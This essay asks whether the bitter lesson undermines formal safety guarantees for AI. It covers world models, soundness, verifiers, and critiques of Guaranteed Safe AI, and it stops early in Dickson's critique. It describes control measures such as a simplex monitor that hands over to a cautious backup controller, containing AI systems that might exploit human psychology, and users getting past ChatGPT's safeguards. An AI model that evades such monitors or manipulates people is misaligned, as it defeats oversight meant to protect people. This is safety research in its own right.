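# Does the bitter lesson apply to assurance artifacts, or only to task performance?

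## What the bitter lesson claims and what an assurance artifact is

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that use large and growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods built on people's knowledge of a problem. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), made this claim in a short essay in March 2019. His examples came from games, speech recognition and computer vision, where methods can be compared by score.

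People now invoke the bitter lesson in a debate about AI safety. Some researchers want to prove mathematically that an AI system will not cause certain harms. Such a proof needs a description of the system's environment, and critics argue that a hand-written description will be superseded, as hand-written chess knowledge was. This objection assumes that a lesson about scored tasks also applies to assurance artifacts, meaning the formal models, specifications, proofs and structured safety arguments that people make so that others can justifiably rely on a system.

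### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, attributes the pattern to a decades-long exponential fall in the cost of computation, which he treats as a generalised Moore's law. Because a research project is short, a team tends to treat its computing power as fixed, which leaves adding human knowledge of the domain as one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others. Sutton grants that building in knowledge and using more computation need not conflict in principle, but they compete for researchers' time and loyalty, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

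He reports the same sequence in field after field. Researchers build knowledge into their systems, which helps in the short term and pleases the researchers. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. Then a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach of using more computation for search (trying many possibilities) and learning (fitting a system to data or experience).

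| Field | What people built in | What used more computation | What decided the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The special structure of the game | Massive, deep search on special hardware | The 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, the world champion |
| Go | Features of the game that let a program search less | Search at scale, with learning from self-play | Games won, some twenty years after chess |
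| Speech recognition | Words, phonemes, the human vocal tract | Statistical models, later deep learning | Speech recognised correctly, first in a 1970s competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored |
| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes, hand-designed image features | Deep neural networks with very little built in | Images recognised correctly |

Sutton gives no figures, but his account hardly needs them because each field had a clear measure of success. The chess researchers who lost out in 1997 complained that brute-force search was not a general strategy and was not how people play. Both complaints may have been fair, but they didn't change the result of the match, and people could see that IBM's machine, Deep Blue, had won without understanding why it made the moves it did.

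The history is more mixed than the table. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who calls himself an outsider to the field, notes in his comments on the essay that Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million chess positions a second but judged them by about 8,000 features, many of which drew on expert knowledge. One feature set the value of a rook behind a pawn that is in a position to capture, and Deep Blue's builders considered it critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid. AlphaZero, a later system from DeepMind, started with only the rules and taught itself the rest, as Sutton would predict. But Sutton's "ultimately" doesn't specify when, and Nielsen guesses (without evidence, he says) that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or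 hard to express mathematically. That qualification matters for safety proofs because engineers can write equations for a car's braking but would struggle to do so for a frightened pedestrian's behavior.

Sutton's closing advice is broader than his four cases. He writes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. Space, objects and agents are just what the writer of a formal model has to describe, so the advice looks like a serious objection to writing one. But Sutton wants the meta-methods to find "good approximations", and whether a good approximation is enough depends on how it will be used.

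How much the lesson rules out also depends on how it is read. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge. She doubts that many researchers in her own field, natural language processing, are seriously committed to the hard reading. The soft reading generalises from past cases, so it may not hold for a new one, and Rogers thinks language models may be an exception. A Go program can generate unlimited games by simulation, whereas a language model learns from text that people have to write. Sutton himself, on a podcast in September 2025, described such models as "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" as well as a way of using massive computation, and left open whether they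 are a case of his lesson. The objection to safety proofs requires only the soft reading and the expectation that the pattern will continue.

### The design under attack

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee of safety. The paper argues for this approach by starting with the weaknesses of testing. Testers can miss existing failures. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A clean record also stops being good evidence when conditions change. Engineers can infer a low failure rate from a self-driving car's million trouble-free miles, but the inference no longer holds if other drivers start driving more aggressively around such cars.

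The design has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states precisely, in terms of that model, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the model, and issues a certificate that others can audit.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather, the car's own parts, and how other drivers and pedestrians might move. The specification would be a set of ranked rules, with avoiding collisions presumably near the top. The verifier then searches for a proof that the car's control system follows the rules in every situation the world model allows. Such a proof is the certificate. If a full proof isn't feasible, the certificate can be a bound on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers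 from 0 to 10 by the strength of the assurance they provide. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and from level 9 upwards the verifier supplies a sound bound, a figure that the true probability of failure does not exceed. On the road, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup system if they don't.

The AI system itself may still be an opaque neural network. The guarantee depends on the world model, because a certificate covers only the events that the model includes. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to include every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too many possible effects. *AI and World Models* (2026) makes the same point about Engineer AI, a proposed system that would design devices and prove them safe, since any such proof depends on the world and therefore on a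 model of it.

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how model error limits the assurance a proof can give. If a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps relative to a model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then one should believe that the system will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even with a flawless proof, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error per step gives a lower bound of about 90 per cent for a thousand steps and about 37 per cent for ten thousand.

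An earlier plan of Dalrymple's shows why people invoke the bitter lesson here. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie ("davidad" is Dalrymple's nickname), describes a plan in which language models of near-human ability would write all human knowledge into a single formal model spanning many scales, and people would check it line by line. Kolly and Segerie expect this to be among the most ambitious scientific projects in history, although Dalrymple thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The obstacles they list include that much of what people know is not in a form a computer can run, and that nobody can yet say how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to contain.

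*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference, lists world models with formal guarantees among its priorities, but warns that sound abstractions of physical laws are still hard to construct.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rate kinds of world model from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if someone built it successfully.

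- Level 0 has no world model. The assumptions about the world lie hidden in the training data and the code. An example is a driving system that learns from recorded journeys to turn camera images straight into steering.
- Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator, such as a neural network that generates the video a car's camera would record after a given turn of the wheel. Nobody can read off from its parameters what it assumes about ice.
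- Level 2 uses a learned system that produces many candidate models of cause and effect and gives each a probability. People test it by checking that it gives enough credence to models they already have reason to believe. For an epidemic, they might check that it takes the epidemiologists' standard model seriously.
- Level 3 uses models of cause and effect that human experts have audited in full, whether or not a machine drafted them. A language model might write a program describing how a drug acts on the heart, and cardiologists would then go through every assumption in it.
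- Level 4 uses models that come with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. An example would be a model of a robot arm with a proof that it allows every movement that the laws of physics allow the arm.
- Level 5 again has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. A proof that a translated computer program gives the same output as the original on every possible input comes close to this.

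Even at the top of the scale, we have to trust something physical. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through their hardware.

The scale is directly relevant to the objection because much of the scale has little to do with writing models by hand. Engineers can write an adequate model where they know or control the environment, as they do for aircraft controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues put such models at level 4 or 5. For systems that deal with human users, the world economy or delicate ecosystems, they concede that a model written entirely by hand may never be accurate enough, in which case machine learning must produce it. One option is to have language models write the model as a readable program, which could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. The main difficulty would be making the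 program predict well.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and suggest giving up some accuracy. The model would then specify a set of possible human actions without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier would have to show that the system stays safe under all of them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) gives learning a larger role. It proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and also build a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can use. The proposal is still a vision, with supporting results for some of its parts.

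### Accuracy, soundness and grounds for trust

Predictive accuracy is how small a model's average error is on test cases. A world model is sound if it allows everything the world can do within a stated domain. A model that assumes pedestrians always wait at the kerb may be right nearly every time, but it is unsound because someone occasionally steps out. A model that allows a pedestrian to be anywhere they could run to in the next second is sound even though it predicts very little.

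In the definition without probabilities, each state of the world has one or more model states that describe it. The model is sound if, whenever the world can move from state x to state y, and model state a describes x, the model can move from a to some state b that describes y. A sound model that starts in a state describing the real starting point therefore covers every sequence of events that could really happen. If a proof then shows that nothing the model allows ends in disaster, nothing the world does within the stated domain will end in disaster either. Dalrymple and colleagues give a probabilistic version under the name "sound abstraction". A sound model can be too cautious, because if it allows nearly everything, it is impossible to prove any useful system safe.

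High accuracy does not provide that guarantee. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in a model's observations, memory or planning can spread into unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates.

Auditability is the degree to which a person or an independent body can inspect a model's assumptions and find errors in them. A model can have either auditability or soundness without the other. A large neural network might be sound without anyone being able to establish that it is. A two-page model in plain equations might be wrong, but a reader has a fair chance of spotting the mistake.

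Inspection matters because safety work aims at justified trust, which is reliance backed by evidence or argument good enough for the stakes, rather than reliance that merely turns out well. Engineers had terms for this long before the present debate. The concepts volume of international standard 15026, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The volume on assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines an assurance case as an "auditable artefact" containing "a convincing and sound argument for a claim", where the argument rests on tangible evidence and applies in a given context. For example, an assurance case for a railway signal would start with the claim that the signal never shows green to two trains on the same stretch of track, then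 support it with subordinate claims based on test results, proofs and stated assumptions.

In that definition, the standard uses "sound" in another sense, the one from logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Both senses of "sound" apply to a safety proof, where the world model supplies some of the premises. If the model omits something that can happen in the world, the proof may be valid while the argument that relies on it is unsound.

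### The objection in premises

With these terms in place, the objection comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Where people build their own knowledge of a domain into a method, general methods that use more computation eventually do better.
2. "Better" here covers the qualities that an assurance artifact needs, and not only the score on a task.
3. A formal model of the world consists of knowledge that people have built in.

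Therefore, learned models will eventually be a better basis than formal models for relying on AI systems, and effort spent on formal models is largely wasted.

Premise 1 extends the soft reading to the future. Nielsen disputes it over dates and hybrids, but the three main views on the question differ on other points.

People who think the lesson applies only to task performance deny premise 2. They argue that Sutton's evidence shows which methods won matches and recognised words, and that nobody in those contests had to produce something sound that an outsider could check. Others accept all three premises and think the lesson applies to assurance artifacts too. In their view, a hand-built model of anything as complicated as society will be too crude to support a useful guarantee, while a learned model's record can justify trusting it. They can also cite Sutton's 2001 note on verification.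 A third group rejects premise 3 and thinks the lesson applies to how people make artifacts but not to how they accept them. They expect learning and search to write the formal models and find the proofs, but they would still have a person or a small proof checker decide whether to accept the results.

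## The view that the lesson is about task performance only

Anyone who denies premise 2 thinks a method could perform best on every task Sutton describes and still be a poor basis for a safety guarantee. Part of the argument concerns Sutton's evidence and what engineers mean by safety, and the rest concerns how much a world model has to predict and how simple it can be.

### What the winning methods won

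Sutton describes the advances in his four fields as gains in performance. Computation and learning produced "dramatically better speech recognition systems", and modern vision networks "perform much better" than earlier methods. Later accounts also measure progress by performance. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* reports that performance in language processing rose more reliably with scale than with clever design, and that accuracy in vision rose with data and computation. In each field, an easily obtained external score showed which method was better, so no developer had to persuade a regulator that a system's assumptions were true.

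These cases therefore support a claim about products that people judge by score, and extending that claim to a model used in a safety proof takes further argument. The mathematician John D. Cook allows for such a limit in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*. He accepts that statistics on enormous amounts of data will beat rule-based systems if all else is equal, but adds that all else often isn't equal.

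The ease of scoring task performance may also partly explain why methods that rely on computation did better. Search and learning need a signal that shows which attempts were better. A Go program that plays itself gets one at the end of every game, over millions of games. Soundness provides no such signal. Suppose engineers want to train a model of pedestrian movement and reward it for being sound. A recording can show that the model is unsound if a pedestrian does something the model rules out, but no number of recordings can establish that the model allows everything pedestrians can do. A model that allows any movement would also get a perfect score. The engineers would have to add a reward for precision, and then decide how much precision is worth one missed event.

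This argument shows only that Sutton's cases don't test premise 2, not that the premise is false. A Go specialist in 1998 could have said that chess was a poor guide to Go, because a Go player has far more moves to choose from. That difference was real, and it delayed the same outcome in Go by about twenty years. Sutton also attributes the lesson to the falling price of computation and the complexity of the world, which have nothing to do with scoring. If those causes are enough to produce the lesson, assurance artifacts are not exempt. *The Sweet Lesson*, a forum post on AI safety, concludes from Sutton's essay that solutions to AI safety should improve as people apply more computation to them.

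Performance on scored tasks also affects safety. Self-driving cars, for example, now use deep neural networks, the most successful method in computer vision, to recognise what is on the road. Dalrymple and colleagues respond by stating the safety requirement for the whole car, because engineers can define a collision mathematically even if they cannot define correct recognition of a pedestrian.

### Varshney's two types of application

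Three years before Sutton's essay, Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, asked whether the usual goal of machine learning is enough to make a system safe. Drawing on the engineering literature, he defined safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected cost of harm when we know how probable each outcome is. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that we could in principle remove, and it leaves some or all of those probabilities unknown.

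Machine learning usually reduces only the risk. Given m examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, the learner looks for a function h that makes the average loss small:

R(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here L measures the gap between the function's answer and the correct one. Varshney gives several reasons why a system with a small average L can still be dangerous. The examples may come from different conditions than the ones the system will meet. Even if the conditions match, some rare combinations of inputs may have no examples, and there the system's answer depends on the assumptions of the learning method. The average is also not very informative when a system will make only a few predictions, such as a diagnostic tool for a handful of patients. And L doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake, which can range from no harm to a death.

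He then divides applications into two types. In Type A, predictions support decisions that can profoundly affect someone's life, as in medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. Mistakes have serious consequences, and developers often don't know whether their data represent the people the system will be used on. In Type B, mistakes have minor consequences and data are plentiful, so minimising average loss is enough. For example, a web portal choosing its top news story can learn from billions of data points and test alternatives on its visitors.

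Speech transcription is one of Varshney's Type B examples and one of Sutton's four fields. Chess and Go also fit Type B, since a lost game harms nobody and a program can play as many games as it needs. Vision can be either type depending on its use, because the same kind of network can sort holiday photographs or look for tumours. Sutton's evidence therefore comes largely from applications where average loss is an adequate goal, while the systems that people want to prove safe belong to Type A.

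The choice of goal can reverse the ranking of two models. Varshney suggests borrowing the engineer's safety margin: let θ stand for the unknown conditions, let R*(θ) be the lowest loss that any available model could achieve under them, and choose h to minimise

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

In an invented example, one diagnostic model has a loss of 1 in hospitals like those in its training data and 50 in hospitals with an unfamiliar scanner. A second model has losses of 3 and 6, and the best achievable losses are 1 and 5. If 99 per cent of test cases come from familiar hospitals, the first model has the lower average loss, about 1.5 compared with 3. But its loss exceeds the best achievable by as much as 45, compared with at most 2 for the second model, so the second does better on the safety margin. Varshney similarly favours models that people can interpret and that leave out features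 with no causal link to the outcome. He accepts that they may lose some accuracy on familiar data, though the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models often lose none.

Varshney has shown that average loss is the wrong score for Type A applications, but general methods might still win on a better one. Worst-case shortfall is also a number, and a computer can search for models that make it small. But somebody has to specify which conditions θ covers, which is already a modest piece of world modelling, and a hazard that nobody included won't affect the maximum.

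A later paper, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), replaces the two types with three settings: cyber-physical systems such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, algorithms that inform important decisions, and data products such as spam filters. In cyber-physical systems, the space of possible outcomes is so large that training examples can't provide even mild coverage of it. More data reduces average loss long before it improves performance on outcomes nobody has recorded.

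### Whether the new criterion shields a losing programme

This argument may sound like an excuse. Sutton writes that the defeated chess researchers "were not good losers", since they responded to their defeat by changing the subject to generality and how people play. Advocates of formal models could be doing the same when they concede that learned models predict better and then say that prediction was never the goal. If they can choose a new criterion after each defeat, no result can count against their research programme.

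The dates support the advocates' view, because Varshney published his definition before Sutton published the lesson, and he adapted it from one that safety engineers already used. Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have to meet certification requirements whatever method their designers prefer. The chess researchers, by contrast, were asking for a quality that wasn't needed to win a chess match.

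A criterion also looks less like an excuse if meeting it improves results that outsiders can count. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Explicit models visibly helped there, but bridges are a favourable case because their physics is far simpler than the surroundings of a general-purpose AI system.

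The charge has more force against the programme's own record. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). One commenter, apparently Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk was among those she answered, called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. He also complained that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but current or near-future AI in general when arguing that they are necessary. Another commenter thought "vaporware" unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several projects were under way. That defence was reasonable at the time, but it weakens as the years pass. Advocates can fairly choose soundness as their criterion if they also accept that failing to build sound, useful models of the systems they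 worry about would count as losing.

### Predicting only what the specification needs

Whether such models are possible depends on how much they have to predict. A forecaster tries to be right about everything that is scored. Dalrymple and colleagues ask less of a world model. It must describe the world in enough detail to express the safety specification, but it can leave out other properties and be imprecise even about those it includes. Ammann's example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the specification forbids anything hotter, it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 20 or 45. Ammann calls this a demand for "accuracy, not exactness", and by accuracy she means soundness, not a small average error.

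How much detail the model can leave out depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest some narrow specifications, such as one for a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, or one for a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. At the other extreme, they consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on almost any fact about the person who follows it, so the model would need to be very detailed.

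For human behaviour, the reply to complexity is the device of listing what people might do without saying which action is likelier. Its technical name is nondeterminism. A model can also combine it with probabilities by using a set C of probability distributions, in which case the guaranteed limit on harm comes from the worst of them:

P(harm) ≤ max over p in C of p(harm)

For instance, engineers may know that between 1 and 30 per cent of pedestrians step out without looking, but not know the figure for a particular street. The verifier then has to assume 30 per cent.

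A nondeterministic model of people can be very short. "Nobody moves faster than 12 metres per second" requires no theory of what pedestrians want or notice, and an auditor can see at once what would make it false. A precise model would have to explain when people hesitate, panic or chase a ball. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would be an artificial general intelligence. A nondeterministic model avoids the need to build one, but it doesn't distinguish likely actions from merely possible ones.

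Dalrymple and colleagues give two further replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the accurate model might exist only as the parameters of a neural network, as a follower of Sutton would expect. The second reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but people who rely on testing don't usually claim to have a proof.

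### When a sound model is too vague

Sound models can be so conservative that engineers can't use them to certify anything useful. The commenter who wrote "vaporware" also called the claim that engineers can avoid this problem "risible".

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about two seconds and 14 metres to stop. Someone standing a metre from its lane and able to move at 5 metres per second can be in front of it in a fifth of a second. If the model allows that movement, the verifier can't certify a car at that speed within 14 metres of such a person. On a crowded shopping street, a car would have to barely move to be provably safe. Engineers can let it drive by assuming that people near the kerb stay there, but the guarantee then covers only streets where that assumption is true.

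Ammann accepts the same kind of drawback in an example from biology. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she proposes comparing every protein it codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling each pair within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. This is far less work than simulating a body, though Ammann says it is still beyond present capabilities. The test would reject some helpful gene therapies, because they need to enter cells too. It is also sound only if viruses have no way into a cell that checking pairs would miss, such as two viral proteins acting together.

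Looking only a short way ahead is one way to limit the vagueness. Someone who can run at 5 metres per second could be anywhere within 5 metres after one second and anywhere within 50 metres after ten, an area a hundred times larger. The black-box simplex architecture, which Ammann describes, relies on this. An advanced controller, which may be opaque, runs the system while a simple, cautious controller stands by. The verifier checks only that, for at least the next two steps, the system will stay in states from which the cautious controller could bring it back to safety. If the verifier can't confirm this, the cautious controller takes over.

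This works for a car, which can brake, but a message can't be taken back once somebody has read it. Ammann says the approach should contain AI systems that might exploit human psychology, among others, and a commenter asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology. A model in which readers may do anything after reading a message is certainly sound, but it makes every message potentially disastrous. Ammann's design tries to avoid the problem by restricting what the AI can convey. The system must prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists, so its only choice is whether to give the answer or withhold it. The commenter asked how much economically valuable work has unique, provably correct solutions, and it could be very little.

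Ammann herself doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or well suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems, where many people's actions average out. A grid operator, for example, needs a sound upper limit on demand at six o'clock but doesn't need to predict each household's use. A model of such a system can be simple and sound and still be useful. The objection about vagueness is much stronger for systems that talk to people, which are the systems many people most want guarantees for.

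### Short rules and complicated play

The last argument, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that a world model may often be easier to make readable than a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The rules of chess are less complex than a policy that plays chess well, and Euclid's axioms are easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. One could leave the policy opaque and check its outputs against a readable world model, rather than try to extract a readable policy from a trained network and prove directly that it is safe.

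Chess shows how this would help. To prove that a program can't lose within the next ten moves, someone needs the rules, which fit on a few pages, and enough computation to consider the opponent's possible replies. They don't need to know why the program prefers one move to another, which in Deep Blue's case would mean understanding some 8,000 features. The rules are also a nondeterministic model of the opponent, because they define which moves are possible without predicting which one the opponent will choose.

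The example fits Sutton's history. AlphaZero learned its policy from self-play, but people had written the rules it played by. DeepMind's later program MuZero played about as well without being given the rules. Anyone who wanted to prove something about its play would still use the written rules, since they define winning.

But chess is an unusually favorable example. Its rules are complete because people invented the game and agreed on them, and Euclid's axioms define the geometry they describe. Nobody has a complete list of rules for a hospital or a city street. Physics has compact laws, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical dynamics wouldn't tell us whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. A world model with compact laws may therefore still need an enormous description of the things those laws apply to.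 Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that whether a readable world model is easier to make than a readable policy is "ultimately an empirical question", to be answered for each domain.

Engineers can sometimes make a domain more like chess by imposing the rules themselves. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, says that a safe DNA synthesiser doesn't need a model of which sequences would harm people. A biosafety board could list the permitted sequences, and the designers would only have to prove that the machine makes nothing else. The proof would then need a model of the machine and of how someone might tamper with it, which is much smaller than a model of the human body. Researchers would have to wait for the board's approval before making any sequence that isn't on the list, and the board's judgements about what is harmless would remain unproven.

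## The view that the lesson reaches assurance artifacts too

People who accept premise 2 can cite an older text of Sutton's, *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), which is mainly about whether a system's knowledge is correct. Sutton argued that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. His slogan was "Never program anything bigger than your head", because if the system can't check its own knowledge, people have to find the errors, and the system can't grow beyond what they can monitor and understand.

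### Sutton's case against hand-checked knowledge

Many early chess programmers wrote rules for what kind of move to make in each kind of position. There were a great many kinds of position, and each new rule could interact with the old ones in unforeseen ways. Sutton recalls that these programs became brittle, needed constant maintenance, and soon lost to programs that searched. Checking the rules against each other also becomes impractical as their number grows. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs that might conflict, while ten thousand form about 50 million, which would take a reviewer 95 years at a minute per pair without a break. Good organisation reduces this work by keeping most parts of a model from interacting, but the amount of checking can still grow faster than the model.

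Programs that search can verify their choice of move, because the search shows what the move leads to. But Sutton points out that planning programs almost never verify their action models, which describe the outcome of each action. People can write accurate action models for chess, but often can't for ordinary life. For example, Sutton may not know whether Leslie will be there if he takes a bagel to her office. AI researchers nevertheless assumed that somebody would enter all the action models accurately by hand, even though these might make up most of the system's knowledge.

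An action model is the same thing as a world model, so this note bears on safety proofs more directly than the 2019 essay does. Someone who denies premise 2 can object that the essay's examples are about scores, but that objection doesn't apply to the note, which is about correctness and upkeep. Suppose a safety proof for a hospital robot relies on a model in which the fire doors open outwards, and builders later change them to open inwards. The proof is still valid, but the model is now false and stays false until a person notices and corrects it.

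Level 3 of the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use requires human experts to audit the whole model. If Sutton's note is right, a model small enough for them to audit may be too small to describe a hospital. But the note is a short argument with no measurements, and its main examples are chess programs and Cyc, a very large hand-built database of common-sense knowledge.

### Who does the verifying

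In a companion note dated one day earlier, Sutton (2001) explained what he meant by verification. A robot with a visual chair detector still relies on people to say which objects are chairs. If it can try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded, it can correct its idea of what it can sit on. Sutton contrasted this with projects like Cyc, where people maintain a public body of knowledge in agreed terms. He wanted an AI that keeps its own representations, "perhaps different from those of others", and tests them as it acts.

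Assurance requires that someone other than the system can check its knowledge. A robot that has sat on a thousand chairs may have excellent grounds for its beliefs, but a safety inspector who can't read its representations can judge it only by its record. Trial and error is also too dangerous a way to verify the knowledge that matters most for safety, such as whether a mixture of gases will explode.

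So Sutton's remedy, self-verification, doesn't suit assurance, but he might still be right that people can check only a limited part of a large body of knowledge. That limit is the same whether they want to hand over the checking or insist on doing it themselves. Someone could accept the limit, reject self-verification, and conclude that nobody can justifiably trust a very large world model of either kind.

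Sutton's later remarks don't settle whether the lesson reaches assurance artifacts, but they weaken any argument that treats it as a law. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel asked whether hand-crafted methods might make sense again once there were millions of AI researchers to do the crafting. Sutton replied that the bitter lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and needn't hold for the next seventy years.

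Elsewhere in the interview he said that finding a mathematical proof is a matter of computation, much like ordinary planning, but "the empirical world has to be learned". He also said that the world is too big for anyone to build everything into a system in advance. Both remarks support the view that the lesson applies to world models, even if it does not apply to proofs. He then raised a problem similar to the auditor's, which is that an AI that takes in knowledge from a copy of itself could be changed or even destroyed by that knowledge. A regulator who relies on a world model trained by someone else faces a milder version of this risk.

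The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports Sutton's view that discovery requires a system to evaluate its own ideas. His examples of what can supply that evaluation are a checkmate, a successful program run, and a formally valid proof. A formal proof is useful for assurance because outsiders can repeat the system's check. But it verifies a conclusion drawn from a world model, and the model itself still has to be compared with the world.

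### Why truth to the world comes first

A proof about a model that omits something relevant gives no assurance, however rigorous the proof. Let M be the statement that the model is sound for the setting in which the system will work. If the proof is correct, the system is certain to be safe when M is true, so

P(safe) = P(M) + P(safe | not M) × (1 − P(M))

If the auditors think M has a 60 per cent chance of being true, the proof alone supports a 60 per cent chance of safety. If M is false, safety depends on luck and other precautions. Rechecking the proof or using a better proof checker doesn't raise the 60 per cent. Attackers have got into formally verified systems through the hardware without needing to find a mistake in any proof.

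Anyone who wants more assurance should therefore work on M. People who hold the second view apply the bitter lesson here. They say that learning from data has repeatedly described complicated things more accurately than experts could, and the world model is a description of a complicated thing. On this argument, it makes no sense to trade truth for soundness or auditability, because an auditor who approves a false model has achieved nothing.

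The first half of the argument is right, but the second half needs a further assumption. Sutton's cases show that learning lowers average error, while M requires that the model leave out nothing relevant. Methods that lower error may also leave out less. For example, city engineers writing a flood model might forget that leaves block the drains in autumn, while a network trained on twenty years of flood records could pick up the seasonal pattern. But the same network could easily miss the possible collapse of a dam that has never failed, which an engineer would include without needing records.

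### Whether a readable model could predict enough

Some critics agree that the model must be accurate but doubt that a readable model ever could be. One commenter on the forum LessWrong thought Dalrymple's plan for a readable world model would very likely be "totally unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labor". The commenter believed that being cautious about what the model rules out would help little, because most of the work is in predicting the world at all.

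In the commenter's example from computer security, a user wants a screen that reliably shows which programs are running on a machine, and an AI system submits code for the machine to run. The code might falsify the screen by exploiting a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A world model would need a great deal of security knowledge, perhaps nearly as much as the AI has, to distinguish such code from harmless code. If the model can't distinguish them and is conservative, the verifier has to reject every program. Engineers could avoid this by running the AI's code only on verified hardware and software, but then the cost of the whole plan depends on the cost of building verified computers.

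A defender of the plan replied that the model has to predict only the variables that matter for the specification. The critic answered that almost anything in the world can affect those variables, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything else. The defender countered that cryptographers can prove a protocol unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it, and that engineers can prove a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate.

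The critic replied that engineers can already check those things with existing tools, and asked whether a new world model would let them check anything important that they can't check now. The defender suggested a model of the human body detailed enough to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. The model would need to cover only that subject, but in great depth, and an AI system that designs drugs could know many things the model left out. Such a model would meet the challenge, but nobody has built one.

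Neither side had a result to support its view, and the critic still considered the plan a roughly reasonable long shot. The critic said that a readable hypothesis that predicts well on a hard task, such as guessing the next word of a text, would be important evidence. Finding one would weaken the case that a model has to be opaque to be accurate.

Another commenter, who strongly supports verified code, described a limit unrelated to readability. A program can come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, which requires a model of the program and the motors. It is much harder to prove that a program won't trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of ordinary requests, because that proof requires a model of everything the program might affect.

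### Dickson's argument against strong proofs

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that strong proofs about AI systems in the physical world are not achievable in the near term. His critique is one of the two most substantive that Ammann addressed in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson's first point is that proofs apply to systems of symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that part of its landing system was free of design errors, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed. He cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of it.

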